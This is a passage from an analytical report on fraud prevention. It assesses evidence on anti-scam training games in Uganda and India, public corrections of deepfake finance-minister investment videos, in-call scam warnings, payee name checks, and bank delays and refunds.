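The share of people who lost any money to fraud fell by 20%, from 7.1% to 5.7%. Bird and Mazer describe this as trained users losing "20% less money to fraud", but the amount lost would fall by the same proportion only if the average loss per victim stayed the same, and they don't give average losses for the two groups. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud network, repeats the confusion in an August 2026 article that gives the result both as a fall in the share of people losing money and as a fall in the amount lost (GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*).

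Bird and Mazer also report 67% more fraud complaints to the regulator, but the rise was 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, or about 51%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a 67% rise would need a base of about 0.54%. They may have used a different comparison group for the 67% figure, since untrained people who received texts complained less than those who received none. A 51% rise would still be large, but it amounts to only about four more complainants in every thousand people.

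### Did the same texts do nothing for untrained people?

Bird and Mazer emphasize the reminder texts, writing that trained people acted on them while untrained people did nothing protective. They conclude that reminders activate skills people already have. The untrained group's score on a broad measure of fraud-prevention ability rose by only 0.026 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

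The comparison has two limitations. According to IPA, untrained people received two texts and trained people received seven, so the messages were not the same. More importantly, everyone in the game group received texts, so nobody can tell whether the texts helped trained people or whether the game alone would have led them to complain more.

It is safer to conclude that two texts on their own achieved little. That fits the results from Kenya and Nigeria, where people also received information but little practice using it.

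### How far to trust the reported losses

The fall in losses is self-reported, and self-reports can mislead in either direction. People who have taken a fraud course and suspect that the survey is about it may be embarrassed to admit they were scammed afterwards, which would make the game look more effective than it was. But a lesson can also help people recognise that they have been cheated, and they would then report more losses. Kubilay and colleagues mention a survey in which 68% of Kenyans with tertiary education reported scam attempts, compared with 50% of those with at most secondary education. They think less educated people may not recognise every attempt.

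The regulator's records, which don't depend on memory, also show a rise in complaints, so it is harder to dismiss the whole result as people giving polite answers. But a rise in complaints doesn't show that people lost less money. In the survey, 18.7% of the comparison group said they had made a formal complaint, while only 0.7% had filed a fraud complaint in the regulator's records. Complaints to phone companies and complaints about things other than fraud may account for much of the difference, though some people may also have overstated what they did.

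None of the published summaries includes the survey's response rate, so readers can't tell whether people who had lost money were less likely to answer. IPA also reports the effects for "IVR content participants", which could mean everyone assigned to the game or only those who played it.

That distinction matters because random assignment makes the two full groups alike, but players chose to play. Someone willing to spend 18 minutes on a lesson about fraud may already have been more careful. If the figures cover only players, some of the 1.4-point difference could reflect that caution rather than the lesson. If they cover everyone assigned, the effect on those who finished the game is probably larger, at about 1.9 points.

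Bird and Mazer report a completion rate of 72.7%, which is high for a voluntary course, though the payments and weekly texts presumably helped. Everyone in the trial had already found and used an automated phone service, so the trial did not include people too unfamiliar with phones to do that. The game is suitable for people who cannot read, but Bird and Mazer do not report whether it worked as well for them as for others.

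### ShieldUp! in India

Roy and colleagues at Google tested their own game, ShieldUp!, on 3,000 people in India. They assigned a third to play it for about 15 minutes. Players meet scammers who use false authority, urgency, fake testimonials, emotional appeals, a sense of duty, or small requests that grow larger, and the game explains the trick after each scenario. Another third spent about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips from the Reserve Bank of India. The rest played an unrelated browser game.

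All participants took the ten-item test mentioned earlier before and after the training. Its mock-ups drew on types of scam including impersonation of friends and family. ShieldUp! players improved at identifying scams more than the other two groups and were still ahead three weeks later. Roy and colleagues call the game's effect moderate and that of the videos and tips smaller.

Both the game and the awareness material also made people more suspicious of genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts. Three weeks later this suspicion had faded, but the improvement in spotting scams remained. This is encouraging if the pattern holds elsewhere.

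However, the researchers appear to have recontacted only the people who had played ShieldUp! or seen the awareness material, so there was probably no untrained group to compare with at three weeks. People were also taking a version of the same test for the third time, and may have become better at the test itself. Those who came back may also have been more interested than those who didn't.

The trial also didn't measure losses. Participants said how likely they would be to carry on with each situation, but they knew they were in a study and had nothing at stake. Google has a commercial interest in showing that users can learn to protect themselves, and the same people designed the game, the test and the trial. These limitations don't show that the result is wrong, but an independent repeat would be more useful than another version of the game.

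### Campaigns without a comparison group

Chang and colleagues list 56 anti-fraud initiatives that, judging by public information, show signs of success. For consumer campaigns, they favour teaching simple, repeatable actions over raising general awareness. The Ugandan routine fits that advice well, but signs of success are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Singapore's national anti-scam campaigns and HDFC Bank's staged deepfake sale in India had no control group. Scam losses also change with police raids, new bank rules and scammers' tactics, and people who notice a campaign may already be more careful than those who ignore it. The HDFC campaign is still of interest because it used an AI fake, which the Ugandan and Indian games did not. Showing people a harmless deepfake resembles giving the weakened dose in inoculation, but only a comparison with people who never saw it could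 show whether it helped them resist a real one later.

### Tips compared with practice

| | Kind of lesson | Telling scams from genuine messages | How long effects lasted | Use of digital finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Tips | No gain, more caution | Tested only at once | Trust unchanged |
| Nigeria | Warning signs, some with examples | No gain | Knowledge lasted four weeks | People said they would use it more |
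| United States | Video or text on techniques | Clear gain at first | Gone by six months without a reminder | Interest in genuine investments unchanged at six months |
| India | Practice game | Better at spotting scams, some caution at first | Three weeks | Not measured |
| Uganda | Practice game and reminders | Not tested, but fewer people lost money | Six to nine months | More saving and borrowing |

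Practice works better than tips, but mostly in comparisons between trials that differ in country, participants and measures. Only ShieldUp! compared a practice game directly with tips, and the game took five minutes longer. Time alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Nigerian lesson lasted up to 25 minutes and did not improve detection.

What people practised may be a better explanation. The Nigerian participants memorised signs of fraud, while the Ugandan players rehearsed what to do when a caller pressed them for a PIN and heard the consequences of their choices. Bird and Mazer report that this rehearsal changed people's practices about as much as their knowledge, whereas financial education typically changes knowledge about twice as much as behaviour. Feedback alone may not be enough, since it did little at first for Geissler and colleagues' participants. They were learning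 to recognise fakes, which may be harder than learning a response that works for both fake and genuine callers.

The effect of training seems to have lasted better in Uganda than in the United States, but trained Ugandans also received seven texts and, in some cases, six audio messages as well. Burke and colleagues also found a lasting effect when they repeated the lesson. Both trials therefore fit the view that the effect of a single lesson fades and that reminders help. In a review of financial education generally, cited by Byrne and colleagues, Fernandes and colleagues (2014) estimated that one hour of teaching has as much effect immediately as 12 hours have ten months later.

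Reach is harder to compare. Tips cost almost nothing to send, but in Kenya they helped people with little schooling the least, and in the American trial the reminder had little effect on the least financially literate. ShieldUp! needs a smartphone. The Ugandan game needs only a free line and a phone that can make calls, so it may reach people who could never attend a course like the four-month one in Bihar. It misses anyone who has no phone, shares one, or speaks a language the game doesn't cover.

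Talk of fraud did not scare people away from digital payments in these trials, though some officials worry that it will. Kenyans who saw the tips trusted digital finance as much as before, Nigerians trusted it more, and Ugandans saved and borrowed more. Bird and Mazer take the Ugandan rise as a sign that people could now tell legitimate contact from fraud. That interpretation needs caution, because trust rose in Nigeria without any gain in detection. Greater use of mobile money shows that people feel confident, but only the fall in losses suggests that the Ugandans' confidence was justified.

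Barasa et al. (2026), in *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use*, plan to separate the two causes in a trial of about 3,500 Kenyans. They will change some participants' beliefs about how common scams are and others' beliefs about their own skill at spotting them, then measure how participants respond to genuine and fraudulent messages. The trial is due to run until February 2027.

### From ordinary callers to cloned voices

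One scammer in the Ugandan game pretends to work for the mobile money provider. This is one-to-one impersonation without AI, and a cloned or synthetic voice would change little about it, because most customers have never heard the voices of the company's phone staff.

Ugandan players learned to "check" by consulting people they trust. This is harder to do when a call comes in a relative's voice, because the caller seems to be one of those people. Players would probably need to practise this case separately in a game.

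A Ugandan-style trial could test this by adding an episode in which a frightened relative, played by a synthetic voice, asks for money. Players could practise calling back despite the caller's excuses. The episode would also have to include a real relative in trouble, because a game in which every such caller is a criminal would teach people to refuse their own families.

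## Can a public correction stop a fake that is already circulating?

Broadcast impersonation should be the easiest AI scam to debunk because the fake is public. A fact-checker can save it, find the footage it came from and show people both. It is harder to establish whether this protects anyone's savings, as a long series of fakes from India illustrates.

### Nearly three years of fake finance minister videos

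In January 2024 a one-minute video on Facebook appeared to show India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announcing a government partnership with a trading platform called Quantum Trade. Gandhi (2024), writing for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM in *Video of FM Nirmala Sitharaman Promoting Crypto Trading Platform Is a Deepfake*, traced the footage to a press conference on flood relief two weeks earlier. Sitharaman had spoken mostly Tamil there, but in the fake a cloned voice spoke English and promised to make poorer people wealthy.

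More versions followed. By 19 August 2025 several were circulating on Facebook at once, according to Storyboard18's *Deepfake Danger* (2025), and the Fact Check Unit of the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office, called them fake. Official notices and press reports record corrections from the unit on at least 16 dates between then and 22 August 2026, with a median gap of 22 days. The shortest gap was two days, between *Viral video of Finance Minister promoting investment scheme is fake* (2025), published on 14 November by the public radio news site News On AIR, and the same site's *Govt Dismisses Fake Video Claiming FM Sitharaman Endorsed Investment Scheme* (2025).

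Some offers reappeared unchanged after being debunked. On 16 April 2026, PIB Fact Check debunked a video promising 550,000 rupees within a week for an investment of 22,000 (Lokmat Times, *PIB Fact Check flags fake AI video of FM Sitharaman*, 2026). It flagged the same promise in May (Outlook Money, *PIB Fact Check Flags Fake AI Video of Nirmala Sitharaman*) and again on 22 August (News On AIR, *Government refutes fake video of FM Sitharaman promoting investment scheme*, 2026). Other offers circulated during the same months. The unit debunked a "Quantum AI" scheme in May (News On AIR, *Govt debunks fake AI-generated video falsely linking FM Nirmala Sitharaman*, 2026). On 31 July, two outlets reported different versions, one promising 250,000 rupees a month (Hindustan Times, *Did Nirmala Sitharaman promote a scheme promising ₹2.5 lakh monthly?*, 2026) and the other 70,000 rupees a day (Organiser,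 *PIB debunks AI deepfake video of FM Sitharaman*, 2026).

These dates show when the unit responded, not when each fake appeared. Two notices close together may concern the same video, and a long gap may mean that fakes were circulating but nobody reported them. The series also can't show that the corrections achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many people would have paid without them. It does show that the corrections didn't stop scammers from using the minister's face.

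Bhatia, in *The ‘Sitharaman’ Deepfake Ad Outran Six Government Debunks in Seven Months*, infers that a single operation is behind the advertisements, because the price stayed at 22,000 rupees while the promised return rose about fourfold between April and July 2026. Bhatia's article appeared on the site of a company that works on deepfake detection. The reported figures support only part of the inference:

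| Reported | Payment asked (rupees) | Return promised (rupees) | Rough return per month (rupees) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 21,000 | Over 500,000 a month | Over 500,000 | Chakraborty |
| August 2025 | 22,000 | 1 million a month | 1 million | Storyboard18 |
| August 2025 | 21,000 | 2 million a month | 2 million | Storyboard18 |
| April 2026 | 22,000 | 550,000 a week | 2.4 million | Lokmat Times |
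| May 2026 | 22,000 | 300,000 a month | 300,000 | News On AIR |
| July 2026 | 22,000 | 250,000 a month | 250,000 | Hindustan Times |
| August 2026 | 22,000 | 550,000 a week | 2.4 million | News On AIR |

The fourfold rise comes from comparing a weekly promise in April with a monthly one in July. Converted to monthly amounts, the promises rise and fall with no trend. The price barely moved, which fits one operation but also fits scammers copying an advertisement that works. NDTV described a security company's report that linked fakes of Sitharaman, prime minister Narendra Modi and Google's Sundar Pichai to the same network.

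Whoever makes them, Bhatia's main point holds. A correction targets one video, and the scammer can replace a video cheaply.

### What the police and Meta did

Hyderabad police opened a case in June 2025 over a video in which the local member of parliament, Asaduddin Owaisi, seemed to promote an investment paying 53,000 rupees a day. Sitharaman also appeared in it, according to Telangana Today's *Hyderabad MP Asaduddin Owaisi’s name misused in deepfake video promoting investment scam* (2025). Khan (2026) reported in *Cyber criminals using AI deepfake videos to cheat people of crores* that by March 2026 people had lost tens of millions of rupees in "processing fees" for nonexistent aid schemes promoted in fake videos of her.

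In July 2026 the Hyderabad police summoned Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to explain how it detects AI scams and fake advertisements. Days later they opened a criminal case against Meta's head in India, but according to Free Press Journal's *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row*, that case concerns altered videos of Modi, not the investment advertisements.

When the national government questioned Meta in August, one of its main complaints was that harmful AI content kept reappearing after being flagged, according to government sources quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Govt shifts to technical talks with Meta on deepfakes, CSAM* (2026). Meta said it was "working hard" on the problem. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that in October the national cybercrime centre still saw such fraud rising and warned about advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that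 used Modi, Sitharaman and the chief ministers of several states to promise welfare payments.

### How a tip becomes a verdict

Fact-checkers learn of many fakes through tip lines. *Tiplines to combat misinformation on encrypted platforms* (2022) describes a WhatsApp tip line as a phone number to which people forward messages for fact-checkers to evaluate. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) has run one for suspected AI audio and video since March 2024. Meta, whose platforms carry many of the fakes, describes it in *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) as a joint project with the Misinformation Combat Alliance.

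Raina, who heads the unit, describes how it handles a submitted file in *Year of elections* (2024). A bot receives the file and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on spotting synthetic media. Staff examine the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. When at least three tools point to AI, they send it to outside forensic experts. They then publish a report, send it to the person who asked, and share the analysis with 12 partner media organisations, which do their own fact-checks.

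The three-tool threshold lowers the risk of calling a real video fake, but a good fake may get past it. Raina says audio is the harder case because the tools often struggle with music or noise behind the voice.

A fake that BOOM checked in March 2025, made with only some public footage and a new soundtrack, shows how much work a correction can take. *Nirmala Sitharaman AI Voice Clone Used To Promote Fake Investment Platform* (Chakraborty, 2025) reports that the advertisement linked to a page that copied the Times of India's masthead but had an unrelated web address. A reverse image search led to a press conference, and Chakraborty found the matching pictures almost six hours into a recording of it. BOOM then sent the clip to the DAU, whose experts noted jump cuts, errors around the mouth, a robotic voice and the wrong accent. An audio detection tool also rated the sound as probably artificial.

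Neither Raina nor BOOM gives a typical time from tip to verdict. A fake cannot be older than the footage it uses, so in BOOM's two cases, the January 2024 fake was at most 15 days old when BOOM exposed it, and the March 2025 one at most 75. Even 15 days would be a long time for an advertisement to run.

The volume of fact-checking is better documented. By August 2024, about five months after it opened, the DAU had reviewed "hundreds" of separate audio and video files. BOOM published 219 fact-checks of AI-generated content in 2025, or about four a week, up from 108 the year before (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*). Of the 219, 78 concerned mass-produced filler such as invented animal attacks, and 45 concerned a campaign of deepfakes of prominent Indians. Chowdhury gives no count of scams. AI cases also rose at the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, from 39 in 2024 to 159 in 2025 (Agência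 Brasil, 2026).

A verdict does not remove the video. Someone still has to ask the platform to act. Bhatia points out that under Indian rules, the platform's deadline starts only when it receives a complaint or an official notice about a particular item. Each new copy therefore needs its own complaint.

Platforms can also fail to act on complaints. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, took up a case about a deepfake endorsement with more than 600,000 views. A user reported it as a scam and then appealed, but Meta prioritised neither the report nor the appeal. It disabled the paid advertisement but left the original post up until the Board selected the case.

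After the DAU alerted ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, the company banned a series of users who had made misleading voices. The bans stop those users from making more fakes with that tool, though they can move to another.

### What decides whether a correction prevents a payment

A correction helps only people who would otherwise still send money. If a rumour spreads quickly and then dies out, even a short delay can mean the correction misses most of the audience. Paid advertisements keep reaching new viewers for as long as the scammer pays, so a late correction can still come in time for many of them, especially if it gets the advertisement taken down.

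Investment scams also take money in stages. *Deepfake Video Scam* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, describes a businessman in Kozhikode who watched a video of Sitharaman and then sent about 14.5 million rupees in 30 payments. A correction that reached him after the first payment could in principle have prevented the other 29. But by then he may have had other reasons to trust the scheme, because scammers typically show victims their small early payments growing and then charge fees to withdraw the money.

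The correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake. Bhatia cites the case of a 71-year-old retired doctor in Hyderabad who saw an advertisement with a Sitharaman video and lost more than 2 million rupees, starting in late March 2026. Republic World's *PIB Flags Fake AI-Generated Video Using Finance Minister’s Name* (2026) reported that PIB had corrected one such video on 13 February, and News On AIR's *Government debunks video claiming FM Nirmala Sitharaman promoting investment platform* (2026) reported that it corrected another on 30 March. The doctor either never saw these corrections or was not persuaded by them.

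Corrections are probably less likely to reach people with little schooling. Bhardwaj (2025), in *Modi Cheapfakes, Election Freebies*, investigated Instagram advertisements that put a cloned voice over real footage of Modi's speeches, so that he seemed to promise free motorcycles. Bhardwaj spoke to manual workers who had left their names and phone numbers under the videos. None of the three he quotes knew the videos were fake until he told them. He spoke to only a few people, whom he found through their comments, so the interviews cannot show how common this is.

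Two of the three had nevertheless refused to pay. Akul Sharma, a construction worker, turned down a demand for 30,000 rupees for delivery and paperwork because "Modi ji said the bike was free". He still believed the video, but his refusal to pay for a gift protected him. The third man paid 400 rupees and sent a photo of his identity card before further charges made him suspicious. A public correction that said "never pay to receive a gift" might therefore help even people who still believe the prime minister made the offer.

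PIB posts its corrections on X, Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Threads and a WhatsApp channel, according to a parliamentary answer that Bhatia quotes. People who follow none of these accounts have to hear about a correction from a newspaper, a radio bulletin or a neighbour. Written corrections are also poorly suited to people who can't read well but could follow the fake video. Meta could presumably do better by showing a correction, as a short video in the viewer's language, to every account that saw an advertisement Meta later removed. The government has asked Meta for moderators who understand Indian languages better, which would help with removing fakes more than correcting them.

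A correction also has to prepare viewers for the next version of the scam, which may use a different face. Telling them that Finance Minister Sitharaman has not endorsed a scheme gives them no reason to doubt a similar video of someone else. In September 2026, the office of Priyanka Gandhi, an opposition politician, had to issue its own alert about AI videos that used her face and voice to sell investments, according to Prokerala's *Priyanka Gandhi's office warns against her deepfake videos*.

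Sitharaman has warned the public about such videos. The Quint reported that she also announced a check that works even if people don't recognise a video as fake. SEBI, India's securities regulator, lets people look up whether a payment address or bank account belongs to a registered investment firm, and it has introduced standard endings for those firms' payment addresses. The check works equally well against broadcast scams whoever appears in the video, but people must know it exists and use a website or app. It would not have helped the men waiting for motorcycles, because no investment firm was involved.

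### Why one-to-one impersonation leaves little to correct

Nearly everything described so far starts with a file that someone can send to a fact-checker, but a phone call in a son's cloned voice usually leaves none. Even if the family recorded the call, publishing the recording would help few others, because the next call will use another son's voice. Khan quotes an official of Telangana's cybercrime bureau who warned that criminals can impersonate executives or relatives in live video calls. The bureau can usefully publish only the pattern these calls follow, which is prebunking.

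Voice notes are a partial exception, since the target can forward one to a tip line and get an answer about that recording. But checking it with three detection tools and a forensic expert will probably take too long if the scammer wants money within the hour. A parent who receives a message in their son's voice would get a faster answer by calling him.

Many broadcast scams also continue in private messages. In the accounts Bhatia gathered, people who responded to the advertisement moved to WhatsApp or Telegram, where someone asked for their identity documents and bank details. At that point the target needs individual help.

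### Can a correction prepare the next target?

Published corrections can help people who have not yet seen a fake as well as those who have. A notice that exposes the script used in one video can prepare someone who later sees a similar one, and it takes little extra work because fact-checkers have already investigated the video.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary scams and false news, not AI impersonation, and it is mixed. Scheibe and colleagues warned past fraud victims by phone, and the warnings worked best against the scheme they named. The South African fact-checks helped only slightly with new stories, and the short user comments on Facebook posts did not help with uncorrected posts. These results suggest that a correction can protect people against a close copy of what it corrects but does much less against a new story.

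That is more encouraging for scams than for news, because scammers reuse brand names and promises. The "Quantum" brand in the January 2024 video was still in use in May 2026, and the 550,000-rupee promise returned after four months. Someone who remembered either one would have recognised a later version.

How well a correction works as a prebunk probably depends on which parts of the scam it exposes. The August 2026 notice on News On AIR named the minister, the amount and the promise, said that the video was fake, and told people to beware of fraudsters. It did not describe the later steps, such as the private message or the withdrawal fee, which change less often than the offer and appear whoever is impersonated. PIB came closer to exposing the method in September 2025, when it pointed out in a post quoted in NewsMeter's *FM Sitharaman endorses Quantum AI?* that one advertisement was posing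 as a Times of India article. Exposing the method should help more with the next version, if the Slovak results on advice about reasoning apply to scams.

Corrections also carry risks. People who see many of them may assume that a video nobody has corrected is genuine. Indian governments run real welfare schemes, so a notice that teaches people to distrust every offer of aid could cost poor families money they are entitled to. Telling people to ask at a government office avoids both problems, although the trip takes time and sometimes a bus fare.

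### What has been counted

Counts of published corrections measure only the effort that goes into them. PIB's unit had published 2,913 fact-checks on all subjects by 1 April 2026, according to the parliamentary answer, and BOOM published 1,067 in 2025. By comparison, Reuters reported an internal Meta estimate, which Bhardwaj cites, that the company's platforms show users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. Meta said that Reuters had given a distorted picture of how it tackles fraud, but even a small fraction of that number would be far more than fact-checkers can examine one at a time.

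Meta told Bhardwaj that user reports of celebrity scam advertisements fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025, relative to the number of advertisements shown. It credits facial recognition, which finds advertisements that misuse a famous face. If that is right, detection on the platform may protect more people than corrections do, because it acts before viewers have to judge whether an advertisement is real. But people report only the fakes they recognise, so more convincing fakes would also lower the rate of reports.

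None of these figures shows how many people saw both a fake and its correction, or how many of them then kept their money. Researchers could measure the effect on payments by staggering a correction, as Kubatana did in Zimbabwe. A bank or phone company could send a scam notice to a random half of its customers a few days before the rest. It could then compare how much each half paid during those days into accounts that police later linked to the fraud. The difference would be an estimate of the payments the correction prevented, and all customers would get the warning within days.

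## What can still be done once a scammer has made contact?

Public corrections seldom reach someone who is already talking to a scammer. Their phone, their bank or a relative can still interrupt the scam before that person pays, and a quick report afterwards may save the money. Most of these measures are forms of debunking aimed at one person at a time.

### Warnings during a call or chat

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a phone scam in which the caller posed as a South Korean prosecutor. The main comparison involved 90 adults aged 20 to 59, who heard the caller's 40 lines and read them on a tablet. Actors recorded the voices, so none were cloned. The caller described an invented case, implicated the target, announced a recorded investigation, asked for bank details and threatened a summons. After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 (an investigator) to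 7 (a scammer).

A third of the participants got no warning, and another third got one alert when the caller asked for bank details. The rest got predictions of what the scammer would say next, along with a scam warning, the police logo and an alert tone. The predictions came from a language model that Kim and colleagues had trained on transcripts of real scam calls.

| Stage | No warning | One warning | Predictions throughout |
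|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded investigation | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Request for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Threat of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed reliably only in the last two stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that a single warning has only a temporary effect, whereas repeated predictions sustain suspicion, but their averages fit this poorly. People who got one warning did not see it until the fourth stage, so comparing the groups over the whole call hides much of its effect. By the last stage, they were almost as suspicious as people who had seen predictions throughout. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the difference between one warning and none at that stage was also larger than chance would usually produce. One well-timed warning may therefore work nearly as well as repeated predictions, and it would be much easier to provide.

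The experiment measured suspicion, and participants had no money at stake. They knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, and every call was one, so the results can't show whether the warnings also make people distrust real prosecutors.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. In a separate test, where half the conversations were scams, the best model classified 98% of conversations correctly and wrongly flagged about 2% of the genuine ones. If ten calls in every thousand were scams, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every 10 scams it caught. Two of the three models small enough to run on a phone flagged about 12% of genuine conversations, which would mean about 120 false alarms per thousand calls. The genuine conversations were all police summonses, so the test didn't measure how often the models would flag a call from a real son who needs money.

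These models do have one advantage against AI impersonation because they use only the words of a call. A perfect voice clone should be no harder for them to flag than a human impostor who follows the same script. But the scam calls in the training data date from 2015 to 2019, and a scammer who improvises or uses AI to write new scripts may be harder to recognise.

Tan, See and Kok (2025) at the National University of Singapore tried a similar idea on chat messages in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*. They showed 78 volunteers eight text conversations, half of them scams. One group also saw a score for how likely each conversation was to be a scam, and a prediction of what a scammer would write next. If the stranger then writes something similar, the target has evidence of a scam, whereas in a genuine chat the prediction looks out of place.

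People with this help classified 95% of the conversations correctly, compared with 90% for people without it. They caught more scams and accepted slightly more of the genuine chats, so their discernment score was 90 points, compared with 79. Most of the gain came from a fake job offer, which only 64% of people recognised without help, while at least 94% recognised each of the other three scams.

However, Tan and colleagues wrote the predictions by rewording what the scammer actually said next, and set the scores by hand from the correct answers. The study therefore shows what an error-free tool could add, and a real one would add less. In a second test, AI-written explanations of why a conversation was or wasn't a scam brought no gain.

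Tan and colleagues also warn that people under 25, who did worst on the job scam, were the least likely to find the predictions helpful. But the published standard errors imply that only one person under 25 received the predictions, so this finding should carry almost no weight.

### Checks on the recipient's name

A bank can intervene when the target is about to pay, whatever the scammer has said. In the UK, a service called confirmation of payee reports whether the name the customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. India's instant payment system, UPI, asks users to confirm the recipient's name before they enter their PIN, according to Chang and colleagues.

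Checking the name on the account should catch a scammer who claims to be a bank but gives an account in a stranger's name. It helps less against a caller with a cloned voice who says, "My phone and wallet are gone, send it to my friend's account," because the target then expects a stranger's name and the check shows one.

Chang and colleagues collect some impressive results for name checks. In the UK, claims about misdirected payments fell by 53%, and several categories of scam fell by 30% to 32%. The Dutch bank Rabobank reported 70% less invoice fraud within nine months of introducing its own check.

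These are before-and-after figures, so other changes during the same months could explain part of the fall. Early results can also mislead because scammers may move to banks that don't yet check names. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the London think tank RUSI, accepts that the check probably helped early adopters but finds limited evidence that it reduced fraud across the whole system.

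Chang and colleagues' claim that the UK check "reversed a decade of rising fraud" now looks premature. Losses to scams in which people send the money themselves rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The check already covered more than 99% of instant bank transfers by then. Losses might have risen even further without it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether they would have.

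### Delays and locked savings

Malaysia's central bank requires a 12-hour cooling-off period when someone registers a new device for a bank account or raises its transfer limit. Transfers are blocked during this period, which gives the real owner time to react. Customers can also use a "kill switch" to suspend their digital banking immediately, and must visit a branch or pass stricter identity checks to restore it. Chang and colleagues report that such measures together cut fraudulent transactions involving malware and phishing by 52% in 2024, and that banks prevented over 399 million ringgit (about $95 million) in attempted fraud.

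These figures cover theft by criminals who have taken over someone's account. A mother who believes she is helping her son pays from her own phone, so the delay would begin only if she had to raise her limit. Also, because Malaysia combined several measures, nobody can tell from the total how much the 12-hour delay contributed. Some criminals may have switched to persuading customers to make the payment themselves, as Jones and colleagues describe happening when banks tighten their controls on stolen accounts.

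Mexico and Brazil have delays better suited to impersonation scams, since they require a minimum wait between adding a new recipient and sending the first payment. Jones and colleagues describe this rule but do not assess its results. In principle, it gives a target time to call the relative back, and scammers who depend on urgency would have to keep the story going for hours. However, families would also have to wait to send money in a real emergency.

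Singapore's Money Lock lets bank customers set aside savings in advance that nobody can transfer online until the customer unlocks them in person at a branch or cash machine. By mid-2025, 370,000 users had locked more than S$30 billion, according to Chang and colleagues. That is about S$81,000 each on average, which suggests that the feature mainly serves people with substantial savings. A market trader who needs her whole balance every week could not use it in the same way.

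### Why people pay despite a warning

Customers learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Chang and colleagues note that name checks often fail on joint accounts, nicknames and businesses with several trading names, so people start treating "no match" as a routine obstacle. Jones and colleagues add that repeated warnings cause fatigue when they have little to do with the payment being made. A specific question such as "Has someone phoned you today and asked for this money?" would probably hold attention better than "Beware of fraud".

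Scammers also isolate their targets. In the script that Kim and colleagues took from real Korean calls, the caller orders the target not to discuss the case with anyone. The caller then asks whether the target is at home or at work, and claims that other people's voices would make the recording useless as evidence. A target who obeys has nobody nearby to object. Scammers may also respond to an alert about fake prosecutors by producing forged court documents. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank staff failed to talk customers out of a transfer.

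*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a study of a warning that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent to customers over 40 in 2020, raises the possibility that people may disregard advice from a bank or the police if the scammer claims to be the bank or the police. In the Korean simulation, the alert carried the police logo, and a caller posing as a prosecutor could say his own office had sent it by mistake.

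Preparing people in advance could make such warnings more effective. People who have heard that a scammer will tell them to ignore the bank can recognize that instruction as a sign of fraud. In Uganda, reminder texts appeared to help only people who had already had training, though the comparison was not fair.

Banks could also protect customers who believe the caller. Jones and colleagues describe systems that let a bank check whether a customer is on the phone while making a payment, whether the call was incoming and how long it has lasted. The bank could then hold a large payment to a new recipient until some time after the call ends. A scammer could respond by asking the target to hang up before paying.

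### Reporting a loss and freezing the money

Instant payments have no clearing period during which a bank can cancel a transfer. Criminals move the money through several accounts, often belonging to "money mules", who let others use their accounts. In the Kozhikode case described at the start, a bank froze the money after one such transfer. A few more transfers or a cash withdrawal might have made it impossible to recover.

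Victims should call their bank or a fraud line before they collect evidence, because no fixed number of hours makes a report early enough. India has a single national fraud line, 1930. Jones and colleagues recommend either one well-known number or a rule that any office must accept a report and pass it on. They also suggest accepting voice messages, which would help people who cannot fill in a form. Their interviewees thought victims were more likely to report a scam if they expected someone to act on the report and did not expect to be blamed.

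The report then has to get through before the money moves out of reach. Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have anti-scam centres that help trace payments between institutions. According to Chang and colleagues, a regional network led by Singapore and Malaysia also connects the centres of several countries, because money that crosses a border can otherwise be lost while police wait for formal requests.

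A cheaper version exists in South Africa, where banks set up a crisis room to follow stolen money from one institution to the next. Jones and colleagues report that the pilot increased recovery by 30% to 40%, but they don't give the starting rate. If the increase is relative, 40% could mean a rise from 10% of stolen money recovered to 14%, or from 50% to 70%.

The same caution applies to any helpline that publishes only the total amount of money it has saved. That total can grow because more people report, even while the share recovered falls. A better measure would be the share of reported losses returned to victims, broken down by how soon they called. This would also show whether people with little schooling call later than others and so lose more.

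### Reimbursement when the money is gone

Victims can also get money back from their bank even if the scammer is never caught. Since October 2024, UK rules have required banks and payment firms to refund people tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally and normally have to pay within five business days. They can refuse if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent, but Chang and colleagues report that firms rejected only 3% of claims because of negligence in the first year and settled 82% within five days.

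In the first 18 months of the rules, victims recovered £316 million, or 88% of their losses, in the cases covered (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). About 301,500 of the 438,300 claims qualified. Reuters' figures in the Miami Herald imply that banks returned about 61% of losses across all scams of this kind in 2025, including those the rules don't cover.

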